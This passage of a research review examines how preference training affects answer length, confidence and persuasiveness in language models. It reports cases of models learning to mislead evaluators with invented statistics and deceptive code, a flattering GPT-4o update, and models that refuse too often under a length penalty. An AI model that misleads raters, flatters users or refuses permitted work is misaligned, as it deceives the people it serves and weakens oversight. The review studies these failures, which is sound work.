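The penalty kept answer length almost constant, but the penalised model got worse at school maths. Its accuracy was 72.0% at the start, 73.7% after the first round and 66.4% after the second, when the penalty began. The second round was also the first to use the model's own answers, so the penalty may not have caused the drop. The model's score on a test of truthfulness rose from 52.5% to 57.6% over the three rounds.

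The training method can also make answers longer. *AIPO* (2024) reports the same growth in repeated training and suggests that a model's own answers to a question are too alike for a reward model to rank reliably. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that some training formulas favour a particular length whatever the reward. The training questions also affect length. In the same study, a model's answers became much shorter when it trained on one dataset but longer when the researchers added a second dataset of maths problems.

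*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the training method can affect answer length. The researchers trained the same starting model in several ways for three rounds or passes through the data. With a reward model that scores answers on three dimensions, an existing method produced answers averaging 3,249 characters. Their own method's answers averaged 1,600 characters and had a higher win rate, both with and without a correction for length. Their method puts the three dimensions on the same scale. If differences between answers become concentrated in one dimension, such as wordiness, it reduces that dimension's weight and raises *β*. The training also cut answers off at 512 tokens, which would have limited their growth anyway.

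Simpler controls have been less dependable. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), one length penalty shortened answers only from 1,709 to 1,613 over four rounds, and another often made them worse without shortening them much.

### Does reading long answers strengthen the bias?

None of these experiments tests escalation, because nobody rated the models' new answers between rounds. Liu and colleagues' reward model was trained on GPT-4's rankings, so their rounds of training involved no human raters.

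Reading long answers could plausibly strengthen or weaken people's preference for them. A reader used to three paragraphs might find a one-line answer suspiciously short. But if readers judge length by comparison, as some of the earlier experiments suggest, three paragraphs will stop seeming impressive once every answer is that long. Feedback could also weaken the bias, if people discover that long answers are often wrong.

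An experiment could randomly assign people to use a chatbot that answers in about 100 words or one that answers in about 400. After a month, both groups would choose between the same pairs of short and long answers, and estimate how likely other answers were to be right. If exposure to long answers strengthens the preference for them, the 400-word group should favour length more. If their choices changed but their estimates did not, they would have learned to like long answers without believing them more.

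A loop could also run through AI raters. If a model trained to write at length then judges answers to train the next model, it might reward length more than the previous judge did. The bias toward length could then grow even if people's taste didn't change. Researchers could test this by measuring the length bias of successive judges.

### More approval but no more right answers

Training could also make answers more convincing without making them longer. Steyvers and colleagues suggested that preference training rewards explanations that convince people, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested a similar idea. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a form of preference training.)

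The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the question-answering task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, the reward depended on passing two simple tests, much like those the evaluators wrote themselves.

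Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. They saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

| | Passages, specialised reward | Passages, Arena reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in outputs people approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
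| Judgements that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Extra wrong outputs approved, per 100 outputs | about 11 | about 8 | about 14 |
| Extra right outputs approved, per 100 outputs | about −5 | about 1 | about 0 |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two, assuming that training did not change the share of right outputs. Wen and colleagues found that it barely changed, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong outputs. People also became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, so this is more than an acceptance shift.

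Wen and colleagues didn't hold length constant, so longer arguments may have contributed. But the evaluators' comments mostly concern content. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and people noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its made-up evidence, which adds content as well as length, was more believable. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model invented statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

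Length is even less likely to account for the results with programs, because the students judged code without any explanation. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, and they more often passed the tests students wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the passage task, the training code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, which left too little information to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. The reward models received none of the passage. Training therefore gave the language model little chance to learn to answer correctly and strongly encouraged it to produce convincing answers instead.

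Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena reward, full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, the model learned little, so much of the improvement came from giving the model and the reward model access to the evidence. They did not repeat the test with human evaluators, or retrain with the other two rewards.

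According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues said they limited the information by design, since human raters often lack the full context too. Most developers would avoid withholding evidence, so Wen and colleagues' results probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary preference training. The results are more relevant to cases where raters can't check the answer. For example, a tenant who gives a thumbs-up to a confident paragraph about joint ownership is judging with limited information, much as those reward models did.

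Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct outputs. Accuracy rose, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than with the imperfect rewards.

### What a length penalty did to confidence and accuracy

If length bias is the problem, the simplest remedy is to subtract reward for every word. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested this on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, with a recent reward model. The researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and ran each version four times. Stated confidence is the probability the model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be right.

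| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

With the stronger penalty, the model gave shorter answers and got more trivia questions wrong, but its stated confidence rose slightly. That confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty seems to have caused them.

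The researchers think the penalty shifted the training from length to confidence. Hedges add words, and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, so dropping hedges would improve the score in two ways. This could explain the rise in stated confidence, but it explains the loss of accuracy less clearly. The loss of accuracy matters more here because it accounts for 15 of the 19 points by which the gap between confidence and accuracy widened, from 24 to 43.

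The researchers didn't test whether the reward model's bias toward confident answers caused the change, or count how often the models refused to answer. The four runs with the strongest penalty also seem to have varied a lot, since the 95% interval for their trivia accuracy is 29% to 52%. All runs used the same starting model and reward model.

The experiment also shows that real training can change answer length far less than the formula predicts. A penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens makes *w* −0.04, and the researchers set *β* to 0.02. If *σ* were 80 tokens, the formula would predict a drop of 12,800 tokens, which is impossible for answers of about 200 tokens. Training stopped after 600 steps and rescaled the rewards along the way, and answers were only 16 tokens shorter than without the penalty.

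Ordinary preference training added only about 12 tokens to answers and left confidence and accuracy unchanged, which complicates the idea of a self-reinforcing loop. The runs were short and capped answers at 256 tokens, so they are weak evidence that longer training would be harmless. But they do show that preference training doesn't necessarily make a model wordy or overconfident.

Readers seem to respond more to stated certainty than to length. If a length penalty makes a chatbot sound more certain and err more often, it could leave readers more confident in worse answers. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would think the penalty had worked.

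Penalising length can have other side effects. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, Miao and colleagues found that models trained with a similar penalty became overcautious and refused too often. A length penalty might also favour flattery. In 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a personal dispute, the replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. In the training experiment, however, the models did not significantly change how often they gave way when a user questioned their answers.

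### Do users' ratings reach the model?

The public can be part of a loop only if ordinary users' reactions influence later models. In 2025, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT to teach its models how to behave, as it explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited flattery, but it did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

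Users' preferences also influenced the decision to release the update. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a new version to a small group of users and looks at their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they use it. Some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it. Choosing which model to release this way can favour whatever users prefer, even if their ratings are never used in training.

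The company's description of its training suggests another route. Before reinforcement learning, the company trains models on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. If the existing models write long answers, new ones could learn to do the same without any new ratings.

This episode shows that users' ratings can affect the model, but OpenAI's account is about flattery, not length. A thumbs rating may also be less biased by length than a choice between two answers, because the user sees only one answer. A tenant might give a thumbs-up to three paragraphs about a lease without knowing that one line would have been enough.

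### What limits length

Developers have a financial reason to keep answers short, because every extra token uses computing time. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites a 2025 comparison in which the leading proprietary models used substantially fewer tokens than models with downloadable weights, and argues that companies that pay to run their own models have more reason to avoid waste. But it cites an Epoch AI estimate that average output length was growing about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and 5-fold for reasoning models. That estimate comes from benchmark questions, where extra working can improve accuracy, so it is weak evidence on whether answers to everyday questions are getting longer to please readers.

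Users have some control over length. Google lets people ask Gemini for a shorter or longer version of an answer, and OpenAI lets them set how much its models reason. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, switching from medium to high reasoning effort produces about 1.6 times as many tokens. These controls separate length from the model's defaults, but only for people who use them. They could also give developers a better measure of users' preferences about length than ratings do, because someone who asks for a shorter answer is judging only its length.

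Some newer training methods shorten answers without rewarding short mistakes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and training subtracts 0.002 points per word. A right answer of 600 words then scores −0.2, less than the −0.1 for a wrong answer of 50 words. If training instead multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length, a wrong answer scores zero at any length, so it can never outscore a right one. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that subtracting for length consistently lowered task performance, while multiplying did not.

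*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific AI model, describes a similar approach that favours shorter answers only among successful ones, and only on questions the model already gets right often enough. In the report's comparison, answers became much shorter while the reward stayed about the same. But these methods need a way to mark answers right or wrong, so they suit maths problems better than questions about a lease, where the only reward available may be someone's opinion.

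Developers can also train a model on concise, correct examples from the start. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that DatologyAI's small image-and-text model averaged about 30 tokens per answer, compared with 1,284 for a similar-sized Qwen model, and was about one percentage point less accurate (69.1% against 70.4%). DatologyAI specialises in selecting training data, so it stands to benefit from this result, and the tests used benchmark questions. Still, the comparison suggests that a model can give much shorter answers with little loss of accuracy.

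Published guidance on how models should behave is a weaker safeguard. OpenAI's public Model Spec, one of the standards it uses for rewarding answers, already discouraged flattery when the April 2025 update came out, but OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery. OpenAI later added one and committed to holding back launches over problems such as hallucination, deception or personality, even when users' ratings are good. To catch an update whose longer answers make people overconfident, a developer would also have to measure readers' confidence in right and wrong answers before releasing it.
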